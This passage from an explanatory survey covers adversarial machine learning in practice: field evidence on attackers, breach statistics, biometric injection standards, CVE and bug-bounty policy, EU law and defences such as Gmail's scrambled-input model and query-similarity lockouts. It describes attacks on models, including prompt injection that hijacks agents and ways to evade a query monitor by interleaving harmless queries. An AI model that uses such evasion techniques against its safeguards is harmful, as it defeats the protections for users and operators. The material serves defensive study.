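Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks on cars, memory chips and agents described so far. Criminals rarely publish their methods, so evidence about what they do comes from company logs, contests, surveys and breach statistics. Apruzzese and colleagues collected much of this evidence in 2022. Four of the six team members worked in industry, at Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence, and could draw on data that academics seldom see. They concluded that real attackers mostly rely on low-effort tricks and guesswork.

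### Blurred logos

They began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. Their searches returned two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

They then asked a security company for the logs of its phishing detector. Phishing pages imitate legitimate pages, such as a bank's login page, to collect passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers to recognise logos and login forms, and sends pages with uncertain results to human analysts. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and flagged 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest were unlike the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

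| Trick | Pages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. None of these tricks requires a gradient, and phishers have used some of them for decades against programs that read text in images.

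But a blurred logo is still a deliberate change to the input, and a person will usually recognise the brand anyway. The phisher also needs only an open channel, since anyone can put up a web page. The phishers were therefore attacking the model by both the access test and the flaw test. The study suggests that they didn't compute their changes, which is a much narrower finding than that criminals don't attack models. This fits Gilmer and colleagues' argument that attackers who can make large, simple changes have little use for tiny ones.

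The sample also over-represents clumsy attacks, because it contains only pages the detector was uncertain about. A successful perturbation would make the detector confident that a page was harmless, so that page would not be in the sample. The researchers also could not prove how the pages they found were made. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that only the attacker could prove this, and call it a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for a proof that is practically impossible to give.

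### Four layers at Facebook

A spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link on Facebook has more to get past than an image classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence:

1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots.
2. The access layer looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The activity layer looks for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users, such as posting very fast.
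4. The application layer examines the content itself, for example for nudity or hate speech.

The deep-learning models that researchers usually attack belong to the fourth layer. The first layer would probably stop a black-box attack that depends on thousands of automated queries. A blocked spammer doesn't find out which layer blocked them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. The layers also share information about suspicious activity, so an account that looks slightly odd may get a lower posting limit.

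Professional spammers can't easily avoid the early layers by posting slowly, because each post earns very little and they have to post a lot. Someone who wants to keep a single picture up to harass a former partner doesn't need to post a lot, so the image classifier matters much more for that person. The account of Facebook's system includes no figures for how much each layer stops, so it explains why perturbations might be unattractive to spammers but doesn't measure how often they try them.

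### Counting queries, and counting days

Researchers often measure the effort a black-box attack takes by the number of queries it makes. This measure can be misleading, as a 2021 contest shows. Contestants had 42 days to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same on screen but got past seven detectors. Ties went to whoever had used the fewest queries. Four teams got every page past every detector.

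| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 42 |
| 2 | 343 | 41 |
| 3 | 608 | 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | 42 |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries, which is the usual measure of efficiency. But the winning team had two people and finished on the last day, so it may have spent up to 84 person-days, compared with at most 12 for the one person in third place. The winners did spend some of that time waiting to see how their rivals did. The fourth team probably automated its attack, so its thousands of queries may have taken very little human work. A criminal who pays for labour and gets queries free would prefer the method that came third or fourth.

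In an earlier malware contest, in 2020, the winning detector stopped 77 per cent of the samples that attackers submitted. It included a layer designed to detect people probing it with repeated queries. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past every detector by hiding each malicious program inside another program.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a 2022 Twitter exchange that computing a perturbation takes little effort, but building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable pattern takes a lot. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them on a large scale. Battista Biggio, a leading researcher in the field, replied that he and his colleagues had only ever meant to show that some ways of building detectors were insecure, not to defeat a whole commercial product. Apruzzese and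 colleagues thought both had a point, because Berlin was thinking of mass attacks and researchers often study stealthy ones.

Research papers could do little to settle the question. Of the 88 that Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed, 63 per cent used image data and only 5 per cent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Just 20 per cent experimented on real systems, and 27 per cent didn't mention costs.

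### Where practitioners see the boundary

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 15 people who built or managed machine-learning products at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees. Two multinationals had refused to take part. In interviews of about 40 minutes, participants drew their system on a shared digital whiteboard and marked where it might be attacked. The interviewers then described particular attacks and asked how these would apply.

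Participants often switched between machine-learning security and system security in mid-sentence. When asked about evasion, one said an attacker would have to know how the company deployed its model and "which keys we use". Another took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a Python library, although the interviewers meant a backdoor in a neural network. A third thought an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the training data.

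Bieringer and colleagues treat these answers as signs of a blurred boundary, but the third may have been sound. If customers' uploads don't end up in the training data, an attacker would have to break in, and the participant was right to think about the cloud's defences. If the uploads do end up there, the participant overlooked a way to tamper with the data without breaking in. The researchers leave open whether companies should treat the two kinds of security differently.

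All thirteen participants who mentioned defences named a conventional one, such as passwords or encryption. Eight mentioned measures that also make attacks on models harder, such as retraining or having a person check the data, but had often introduced these for other reasons. Four considered attacks on models the responsibility of someone else, such as a client or another team.

Participants also saw the model as part of a larger system. Eleven described their project as a sequence of steps, six of them mentioned several models or pipelines, and five placed the whole pipeline inside a larger product. This view is closer to that of Evtimov and colleagues than to most research on robust accuracy. But it didn't necessarily make the participants better at finding threats. When asked to specify a threat, one with 15 years' experience answered that it was "like everywhere".

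A sample of fifteen people from small companies cannot show how common these views are. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues followed up with an anonymous questionnaire, which 139 practitioners from at least 26 countries completed. Twenty-four of them (17.3 per cent) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. The researchers sorted the respondents' descriptions of these incidents as follows.

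| What happened | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Attack specific to machine learning | 5 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other conventional attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Unclear or no description | 9 |

Even the five cases are doubtful. Two involved self-driving vehicles that had misread images, and the respondents weren't sure anyone had caused the errors on purpose. A third involved job seekers who spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. The other two were cases of poisoning. In one, staff labelling training data at a partner company feared that automation would replace them, so they stalled or sabotaged the work.

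The questionnaire also asked about security challenges before naming any attack. Grosse and colleagues classified 35 of the concerns as conventional security and 21 as machine-learning security, and only three respondents named evasion. Another 52 concerned data, often in terms too vague to classify. People who knew about attacks on machine learning worried about them more, so the low level of concern may partly reflect who answered. But some people declined to take part because they thought the subject irrelevant to their work, which would make the figures overstate concern.

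Eleven respondents said evasion was unimportant to them because an attacker couldn't access the input. One listed multi-factor login, access rules and encryption as protection. This reasoning is good for a model that processes files on a hospital's internal network but poor for one that reads road signs.

### Breaches in 2025 and 2026

Since then, larger surveys have begun to include breaches that involve AI. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Thirteen per cent, or about 78, reported an incident involving an AI model or application, and they could choose more than one type of incident.

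| Type of incident | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain, including compromised apps, plug-ins and APIs (interfaces between programs) | 30% | 23 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data from outputs) | 24% | 19 |
| Model evasion | 21% | 16 |
| Prompt injection | 17% | 13 |
| Data poisoning | 15% | 12 |

IBM emphasised that the supply chain ranked first. But the other four types are attacks on a model or its data. If every organisation chose at least one type, at least 70 per cent reported such an attack. At first sight, this contradicts the picture from 2022.

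That reading is uncertain. The figures come from interviews with managers, and the report doesn't explain how a company would recognise model inversion, which may appear in the logs only as ordinary queries. The same report calls evasion "relatively rare". Of the affected organisations, 97 per cent also lacked proper access controls for AI, so some attackers may have reached the model only because access wasn't properly restricted.

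Some of the categories also describe how an attacker reaches a model, while others describe what the attacker does to it. An attacker might reach a model through a compromised plug-in and then reconstruct its training data, and that incident would count under two headings. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) describes a similar chain, in which an ordinary code-injection flaw lets an attacker perform a prompt injection by altering a model's inputs. Counting incidents by type doesn't show how many needed both steps.

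The next year's figures give clearer evidence of weaknesses in the systems around the model. According to IBM (2026), more than 20 per cent of 602 breached organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27 per cent) and badly configured cloud services (also 27 per cent). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many of these breaches came from weaknesses in the organisations' wider systems rather than flaws in a particular model. IBM sells products to fix such weaknesses, but its conclusion agrees with other accounts. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) lists the dangers around deployed language models as servers without authentication, configuration files that expose keys, and compromised software libraries.

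Attacks on the model itself may still do more damage when they happen. In the 2026 data, model inversion cost an average of $6.07 million and prompt injection $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for breaches of all kinds. IBM's researchers, quoted in OODA Loop's *As data breaches grow costlier ungoverned AI creates new risks*, distinguish these "behavioral attacks" from traditional exploits because recovery involves restoring trust in the model as well as repairing the system.

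Experts disagree about how much weight to give the model and the system. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the views of 272 specialists, one of whom wrote that the vulnerability is in the AI system and not in the model. In another comment, a specialist wrote that it was unrealistic to hold model developers mainly responsible for security vulnerabilities, which was the consensus view.

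### Attackers with AI tools

Attackers now use AI, but mostly for familiar crimes. IBM classed one in four malicious breaches as AI-enabled, 56 per cent more than a year earlier. Most of these involved malware made with AI or impersonation with faked voices or video. For example, an attacker might clone a manager's voice to obtain a password, which uses a model without attacking one.

Breach statistics across all kinds of targets show the same preference. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), software flaws were the entry point for 31 per cent of breaches, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time. Suppliers and other third parties were involved in 48 per cent. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matches a year of Anthropic's investigations into malicious uses of AI with ATT&CK,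 MITRE's standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. MITRE lists attacks on machine learning in a separate catalogue, ATLAS, so this mapping would probably miss perturbations.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026) still reported that attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain attacks to attacks optimised against a model. Its 25 authors include people from Microsoft, IBM and Qualcomm, and their judgement deserves some weight. But the paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues and a later study by Grosse and colleagues for this claim, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

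The pattern of 2022 therefore seems to hold for computed perturbations, though the evidence is mostly indirect. It no longer describes attacks on models in general, because prompt injection has become a recognised cause of breaches. Like the blurred logo, prompt injection can work without gradients, and someone who can write a persuasive email can attempt it.

### Why there are so few reports

The number of attacks that appear in a public database depends on much more than the number that take place:

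reported attacks = attacks × share noticed × share recognised as attacks on the model × share disclosed.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 attacks. Victims notice 200 of them, recognise 20 of those for what they are, and disclose two. The database then contains two reports, the same number that the search for "evasion" returned in 2022.

Attacks may well go undetected. Six people in Grosse and colleagues' survey thought that evasion mattered to their work but did not regard it as a security issue. One suggested that "it may be a case of overfitting", meaning that the model had learned its training data too closely. People who think this way will send the failure to the training team, and nobody will record an attack. Evidence can also disappear if logs are not kept long enough. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that EU law requires logs to be kept for at least six months,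 which may be too short to uncover a compromise that an attacker builds up gradually.

In phishing and malware, where researchers have been able to examine what attackers or contestants did, the best-supported explanation is that they prefer methods that are easier than perturbations. That preference can change as the effort involved changes. Berlin's laborious step was writing the attack tool, and AI that writes software makes that step easier. But AI also makes phishing and the search for software flaws easier, so perturbations may remain less worthwhile even as they take less effort. Verizon's figures suggest that attackers do switch methods, since the exploitation of software flaws overtook stolen credentials as AI cut the time such attacks take from months to hours.

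Low stakes may explain the rest. Seven of the 15 people interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. One who worked in medicine couldn't see what anyone would gain by fooling the company's model, although the dishonest doctor in the earlier hypothetical case would do it for insurance payments. If stakes matter, attacks on models should appear first where a single wrong answer is worth money. One interviewee who worked in cybersecurity had already seen "plenty of cases" in which ordinary criminals carried out semi-automated fraud through gaps in AI systems or the processes around them, probably without knowing that adversarial machine learning existed.

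## How standards, vulnerability reports and law draw the line

To open a bank account online, applicants point a phone at their face and then at an identity document, and software decides whether the face belongs to a live person and matches the document. A fraudster who fools the software can open an account in someone else's name. The laboratories that evaluate these products have drawn a clearer line between the attacks they test for and those they don't than most researchers who study perturbations have.

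### In front of the camera and behind it

The standard ISO/IEC 30107-1 identifies nine points where an attacker could target a biometric system. A presentation attack happens at the first point, where the attacker holds something up to the sensor, such as a mask, a printed photograph or a phone playing a video. An injection attack happens at the second, just behind the sensor, where the attacker replaces the captured picture before the software extracts the features of the face. The ISO/IEC 30107 series covers only presentation attacks, while *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a 2024 technical specification from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), covers only injection attacks.

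Injection became attractive as products got better at spotting presentation attacks. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) explains that good software now easily detects a face shown on a screen, so an attacker does better to feed in a deepfake as a video stream. Carta, who edited the European specification and directs a testing laboratory, quotes a 783 per cent rise in injection attacks in 2024. The figure comes from iProov, which sells protection against these attacks. It doesn't show how common they are, because no starting number is given.

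The line between presentation and injection attacks follows the access test. Wearing glasses printed with an adversarial pattern is a presentation attack, while adding the same pattern to the video with a virtual camera (a program that other software treats as a real camera) is an injection attack, even if the face-matching model receives almost the same picture. The attacker usually owns the phone or computer, though, so he hasn't broken into anything that belongs to the bank. He has system control only in the sense that the bank intended the real camera to be the only source of video.

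The first working draft of an international version, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), divides every injection attack into a method and an instrument. The method is the means of inserting false data, such as a virtual camera or a device that intercepts the pictures in transit, like the one on the car's camera cable. The instrument is the false sample itself, such as an old recording or a deepfake. The draft recommends defending against both. Defences against the method include detecting virtual cameras and authenticating the real one. Defences against the instrument include looking for blur around the mouth and asking the user to turn their head in a randomly chosen direction.

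The redundancy argument is incomplete for this arrangement. A fraudster with a virtual camera controls every pixel and, as the argument predicts, replaces the whole picture. But if the bank's server makes the decision, he can't set the output directly. His video still has to pass one model's check that it looks natural and another's that it matches the victim's face, so a better model still makes his work harder.

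The two kinds of attack also lead to different tests. Laboratories that test for presentation attacks report how often each type of fake gets through. Injection tests need much less repetition. Under the ISO/IEC draft, one success identifies a vulnerability, and a second shows that an attacker can exploit it. The only error rate in the draft is the share of genuine users that the product rejects. At the middle level of testing, the laboratory spends 25 working days and tries at least two methods and ten types of instrument. At the highest level it spends at least 30 days and tries three methods and 15 types. If it finds no way to inject anything in that time, it doesn't have to make any deepfakes. A product with a well-protected app could therefore pass without anyone testing its deepfake detector.

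The draft also scores the effort behind each successful attack, as a work factor in points. Discovery points cover the first success, and exploitation points cover repeating it under real conditions. The table scores two invented attacks, leaving out the points for human supervision and criteria on which both attacks would get zero.

| Criterion | Software virtual camera | Custom-built fake camera |
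|---|---|---|
| Time to discover | Under 7 days: 3 | Under 25 days: 6 |
| Time to exploit | Under a day: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise to discover | Proficient: 2 | Expert: 5 |
| Expertise to exploit | Proficient: 2 | Proficient: 2 |
| Equipment to discover | Standard: 0 | Bespoke: 4 |
| Equipment to exploit | Standard: 0 | Bespoke: 6 |
| Total | 10 (basic) | 26 (enhanced basic) |

At the middle level, an attack that scores 40 or more does not count against the product, so a product can pass even if the laboratory attacks it successfully. The pass is still informative because the certificate indicates roughly how much effort the product withstands, which robust accuracy does not.

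ISO gave its standard on detecting biometric injection attacks to a joint group from its information security and biometrics committees because injection involves both fields, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. In July 2026, the European specification was still the only formal one in operation, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

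### Adversarial examples in vulnerability catalogues

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives a number to each publicly known flaw in a software product. US civilian agencies have to patch "known" vulnerabilities, which in practice means those with a CVE number, and commercial scanners look up a program's version and list the CVE numbers that match. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE numbers too.

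In March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, published a note on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's parameters. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can influence the inputs can force such models to make arbitrary mistakes. The note's usual fields are nearly empty. CERT/CC had notified no vendor, because the note concerns no particular product. It gave no severity score and knew of no specific practical solution, but recommended adversarial training together with ordinary layers of defence. The formal definition also seems too strong. If the permitted change can be arbitrarily small, most inputs are safe, because a small enough change won't move them across the model's decision boundary.

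Flaws in algorithms have received CVE numbers. MD5, an old checksum algorithm, has one because attackers can make two different files with the same checksum. A company that uses MD5 can switch to a better algorithm, but a carmaker has no known replacement for gradient descent. Spring and colleagues note that assigning a CVE number to a faulty communications protocol makes the protocol's designers responsible for the repair. Nobody has that responsibility for gradient descent, but a trained model is easier to deal with because whoever released it could release another.

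Spring and colleagues also made a version of the redundancy argument. They noted that computers usually either allow changes to a file or refuse them, and thought a small norm bound plausible only where something else, such as a human guard, enforces it.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a companion to the CVE list of specific vulnerabilities, covers adversarial perturbations in entry CWE-1039. The entry describes a type of mistake, like "buffer overflow", not a flaw in a particular product that someone should patch.

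The CVE Program has since been working out a policy. A survey on what counts as an AI vulnerability produced "surprisingly mixed results", according to CVE Program minutes (2025). By October its AI working group had a draft playbook, and it told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. *No CVE, no problem?* (Keller) describes the group's early conclusion that a prompt injection generally shouldn't receive a CVE number if it only gets past a filter, but can if it exposes personal data.

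NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that when a perturbed stop sign fools a classifier, the model is applying its parameters as trained, and the fault lies with the application that failed to detect or limit the hostile input. It compares the model to a database that correctly runs a malicious query that a website failed to screen.

The comparison is weak for a car, which cannot separate hostile light from ordinary light the way a website can separate a customer's text from its database commands. A program that overruns a buffer is also running exactly as written. NVIDIA's second test, whether a vulnerability number would help users find and fix a particular model, is a better argument. If nearly all models share the weakness, a number adds nothing to what is already known. This test also explains NVIDIA's one exception, for deliberately poisoned models,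 since users can find and delete the poisoned file.

CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre, lists a prompt injection flaw in GitLab that lets an attacker extract the contents of a private issue. The entry gives the affected versions, from 16.0 up to 17.6.5 in one series, so an administrator knows what to install. The update may leave the language model behind the feature as easy to fool as before.

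### What companies pay for

Bug bounty rules show where companies draw the line, because they set out which flaws a company will pay outsiders to report. Google (2023) accepted reports of prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or property. It did not accept reports of users getting a product to produce bad content in their own sessions, where there is no victim.

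Google's dedicated AI bug bounty programme of October 2025 excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, though the company encourages people to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. SecurityWeek describes the excluded reports as content-related, so a prompt injection that damages someone's account may still qualify because of its effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that a single panel now compares each report with the reward tables for both abuse and security and pays the higher amount, so researchers don't have to guess whether a bug counts as abuse or security.

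OpenAI handles reports through several programmes. The CVE policy of OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour. It also generally excludes flaws on the company's own servers, because CVE numbers are for software that OpenAI distributes. The *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts reports of problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities, including an attacker's text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent. Staff may move a report between the safety and security teams. The private *Bio Bug Bounty* pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's biological safeguards.

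OpenAI may pay for flaws outside its listed categories if there is a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a condition quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*. This is close to the repair test, since it favours reports of problems an engineer can fix, unlike a general sensitivity to perturbations.

### NIST's capabilities

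NIST's 2025 taxonomy doesn't have to make anyone responsible for a repair, so it can classify attacks more freely. It sorts them by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and can do. For classifiers and similar models, the six capabilities are control of the training data, the model, the test data or the source code, the ability to query the model, and a "label limit", which is actually a restriction that prevents the attacker from choosing the labels on training examples. For example, an attacker may be able to post misleading pictures online but not decide how a company's staff will label them.

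For generative models, NIST also uses "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that the model reads while running. A stranger who emails someone's agent has this capability. The term describes an open channel much more closely than "testing data control", which covers both a sticker and a device on a cable.

### Two European laws

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers both machine-learning security and system security. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. It also lists AI-specific attacks that providers must address where appropriate: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. Providers are responsible for these as well as for ordinary security, so they can't avoid the duty by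 arguing that an attack belongs to the other field.

The article still distinguishes accidents from attacks. A separate paragraph covers robustness against errors and faults, including those that arise from the system's surroundings. If a camera misreads a face because of bad light, that is a robustness problem, whereas a misreading caused by a printed pattern is a cybersecurity problem, although the same retraining might fix both.

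The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which include most connected devices and software. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI product that meets those requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 demands. A maker of cameras that identify people in a crowd therefore has to deal with adversarial patterns as well as encrypt links and issue prompt updates. It also has to deal with bad light, under Article 15's separate accuracy and robustness requirements.

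The Cyber Resilience Act also bans the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and it defines "exploitable" as usable by an attacker under practical operating conditions. Nearly every image classifier has a known vulnerability under CERT/CC's broad view of the term. The reference to practical conditions offers a sensible way to avoid banning them all, since faint noise that requires exact control of the pixels would probably not count as exploitable, while a printed pattern that works from across a street might.

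Cars and banks' online identity checks, two of the main examples in this area, largely fall outside these rules. Cars have their own type-approval legislation, so the Cyber Resilience Act excludes them and Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply to them directly. The AI Act's category of remote biometric identification excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, as a bank's online check does.

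Under the original AI Act, the requirements for most high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers need to check the latest amended text to know whether Article 15 already applies to them. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

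### Who receives the report and who repairs the flaw

A vulnerability report goes first to whoever runs the reporting address, and that team often can't fix the problem.

| Report | Likely first recipient | Who can repair it | What may go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake sent through a virtual camera | Maker of the identity check | App developers and the detector's trainers | A test of the cryptography |
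| Device on a car's camera cable | Carmaker's security team | Engineers responsible for the link | Little, if the link can authenticate pictures |
| Sticker that hides a stop sign | Carmaker's security team | The detector's supplier, or designers of the tracking rules | A warning to other users of the model |
| Email that makes a hosted agent leak data | A safety or security bounty | The company that runs the agent | A public record |
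| Backdoored model file | The file's publisher | The publisher, with a clean file | Agreement on whether it needs a CVE number |

Biometric standards explicitly leave out parts of system security. The presentation standards cover one of the nine attack points, and the injection specifications cover another. The other seven include changing the match score and altering the stored faces. The general standard on evaluating biometric security from ISO/IEC (2025) sets no requirements for databases or communication channels. The injection specifications exclude the evaluation of cryptography, even though ISO/IEC expects most defences against injection methods to depend on it. A bank that buys a product with every biometric certificate therefore still needs an ordinary security test.

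The sticker is harder to handle because no second test would catch it. Suppose three carmakers buy the same detector, and a researcher tells one of them about a sticker that makes it miss stop signs. The security team has no code to patch, so it passes the report to the supplier, who retrains the detector for that customer. If the flaw had been in the camera's driver software, the other two carmakers could have used its CVE number to find out which versions to replace. With the sticker, they depend on the supplier deciding to tell them. The supplier could still request a CVE number. Under the CVE rules that Spring and colleagues quoted in 2020, an issue had to count as a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one.

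## What each view implies for defence

When a carmaker learns that a sticker can hide stop signs from its detector, it can pay to retrain the detector or to add a map of known signs and a second kind of sensor. People who take the systems view would start with the map and the sensor, because they regard every model as fallible and want the rest of the system to cope with its mistakes. Those who take the model view think some failures arise in the model and can only be fixed there, so they would retrain the detector first.

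### The case for each view

More than a decade of work on robust models has produced no complete defence, which is a good reason to look beyond the model itself. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, add that fooling the model is only one step in an attack. The attacker first has to find the model, learn how it behaves and get an input to it, and the defender can interrupt any of these steps. Yet all 31 defences against adversarial perturbations in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, either filter the model's inputs or try to make the model more accurate under attack.

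A tax fraud in China shows how a defence outside the face-recognition model might have stopped an attack. The fraudsters animated photographs of real people with a deepfake app and used a modified phone to send the video straight to a face-recognition program, bypassing the camera. The fraudsters stole $77 million, according to Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. Raff and his co-authors propose that people register in person and receive a cryptographic key for signing. A thief with only a photograph could not then have signed an invoice, even if the face recognition was easy to fool.

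The key works because the tax office wants to know who is sending the invoice, and a face is only one way to find out. A malware scanner has no such alternative, because anyone may send it a file and the operator wants the model's judgement of that file. *DecisionRobust* (2026) tests models on similar tasks, such as recognising spam, unsafe text and injected instructions, where the person who would gain from a wrong answer often wrote the input.

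Limiting the model to a fixed list of answers doesn't remove the problem. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that choose from such a list, for example to decide whether a string in published code is a real password or a placeholder. In cases the model had first got right, adding text to the evidence produced the wrong answer the attacker wanted in 32 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. Accepting only confident answers did not reliably stop the attacks.

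Those wrong answers were all on the permitted list, so a reference monitor would have let them through. *Conflux* (2026) describes mixed defences in which a rule outside the model decides which actions are admissible and a model-level rule chooses among them. For the password scanner, both "real" and "placeholder" are admissible, so security depends entirely on the model-level rule.

### A model that Gmail relied on

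In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found a model of this kind inside Gmail. Running every malware scanner on every attachment would take too long, so a small model called Magika identifies the file type and sends the file to a suitable scanner. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, the scanner best suited to PDFs may never check it.

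Google had published Magika's parameters, so an attacker could compute the best changes without breaking into anything. Changing 13 bytes, in places such as comments that don't affect how a file works, fooled Magika 90 per cent of the time. The researchers also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account. They had to remove the .pdf ending from its name, because an ordinary rule would otherwise have sent it to the PDF scanner. That rule made the attack less convenient but could not correct Magika's misclassification.

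Adversarial training was a poor defence. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99 to 97 per cent when the training covered changes to 10 bytes, and to below 90 per cent when it covered 15. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training covered still succeeded nearly every time.

The researchers instead trained a private version of the model on scrambled files. Before the model reads a file, a program uses a secret key to scramble each 16-byte block with one round of AES, a standard cipher that normally uses at least ten rounds. An attacker who had trained 512 substitute models fooled this version only 20 per cent of the time by changing 50 bytes. Google now uses this defence in Gmail.

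The secret key is a tool from system security, but it works here only because the model was retrained to read scrambled bytes. The defence is also limited, because an attacker who steals both the key and the model's parameters can again compute changes exactly, and a malware author may be able to change far more than 50 bytes.

### Threat models, work factors and lockouts

Evtimov and colleagues set out a broader programme for the systems view, starting with a threat model that covers what an attacker could gain and how much effort each route would take.

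Eykholt and colleagues asked such questions about a published attack on a model meant to detect hospital staff who open patient records without good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who hides one improper access among many innocent-looking ones. Even in the version of the attack with partial knowledge of the access log, the attacker knows about 24,700 of the week's 82,500 entries, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. Someone in the IT department might know enough, but could probably bypass the model.

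The next step in the programme is to raise the work factor, so that a small effort by the defender forces the attacker to make a much larger one. Evtimov and colleagues noticed that attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the software and the model. They therefore suggest that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs, much as a phone locks after several wrong PINs.

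Eykholt and colleagues tested a lockout on a model that classifies small colour photographs. Attacks that query a model usually change the picture in small steps, so successive queries look alike. A program called Blacklight compared each round of queries with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if two were too similar. The table shows how many of 100 attacks succeeded before an alarm.

| Attacker's knowledge | Model | No lockout | With lockout |
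|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Ordinary | 100 | 41 |
| Parameters | Adversarially trained | 100 | 7 |
| Outputs only | Ordinary | 100 | 24 |
| Outputs only | Adversarially trained | 100 | 13 |

Without the lockout, adversarial training only slowed the attacker down, raising the average number of queries from about 7 to 21 in the attack that used the parameters. With the lockout, those extra queries gave Blacklight more chances to detect the attack, so the two defences worked much better together than either did alone.

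An attacker can avoid the alarm by sending harmless pictures between the suspicious ones. Against the adversarially trained model, 35 harmless rounds between attempts raised successes from 7 to 25, and longer gaps let nearly every attack through. This takes time and may cost the attacker money. To catch an attacker who spreads the queries over many accounts, the detector would have to compare all users' queries. Such comparisons caused no false alarms in a check on more than 130,000 ordinary pictures and voice commands.

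A lockout does not stop an attacker who can prepare the input elsewhere. Anyone could attack a downloaded copy of Magika without querying Gmail, and a car's owner can test in private whether stickers fool it. Eykholt and colleagues accept that defending against an input prepared in advance requires a robust model.

Evtimov and colleagues also recommend inputs that are hard to forge. If a car measures depth as well as colour, the attacker has to build a solid object, which is harder to make and easier to notice than a printed pattern. Combining several independent kinds of input makes the attacker's task harder still. For video, they suggest treating labels that flicker from frame to frame as a possible sign of an attack.

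### Familiar practices that transfer badly

The same researchers found that several standard security practices, including input checking, work poorly on learned models. A web form can reject 31 February because everyone agrees that no such date exists. A car should ignore a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, but the large labelled image datasets don't distinguish printed objects from real ones. Detecting fake voice recordings posed the same problem in 2020, when the standard dataset for it held only 18,000 clips, compared with over 65,000 in a speech recognition dataset.

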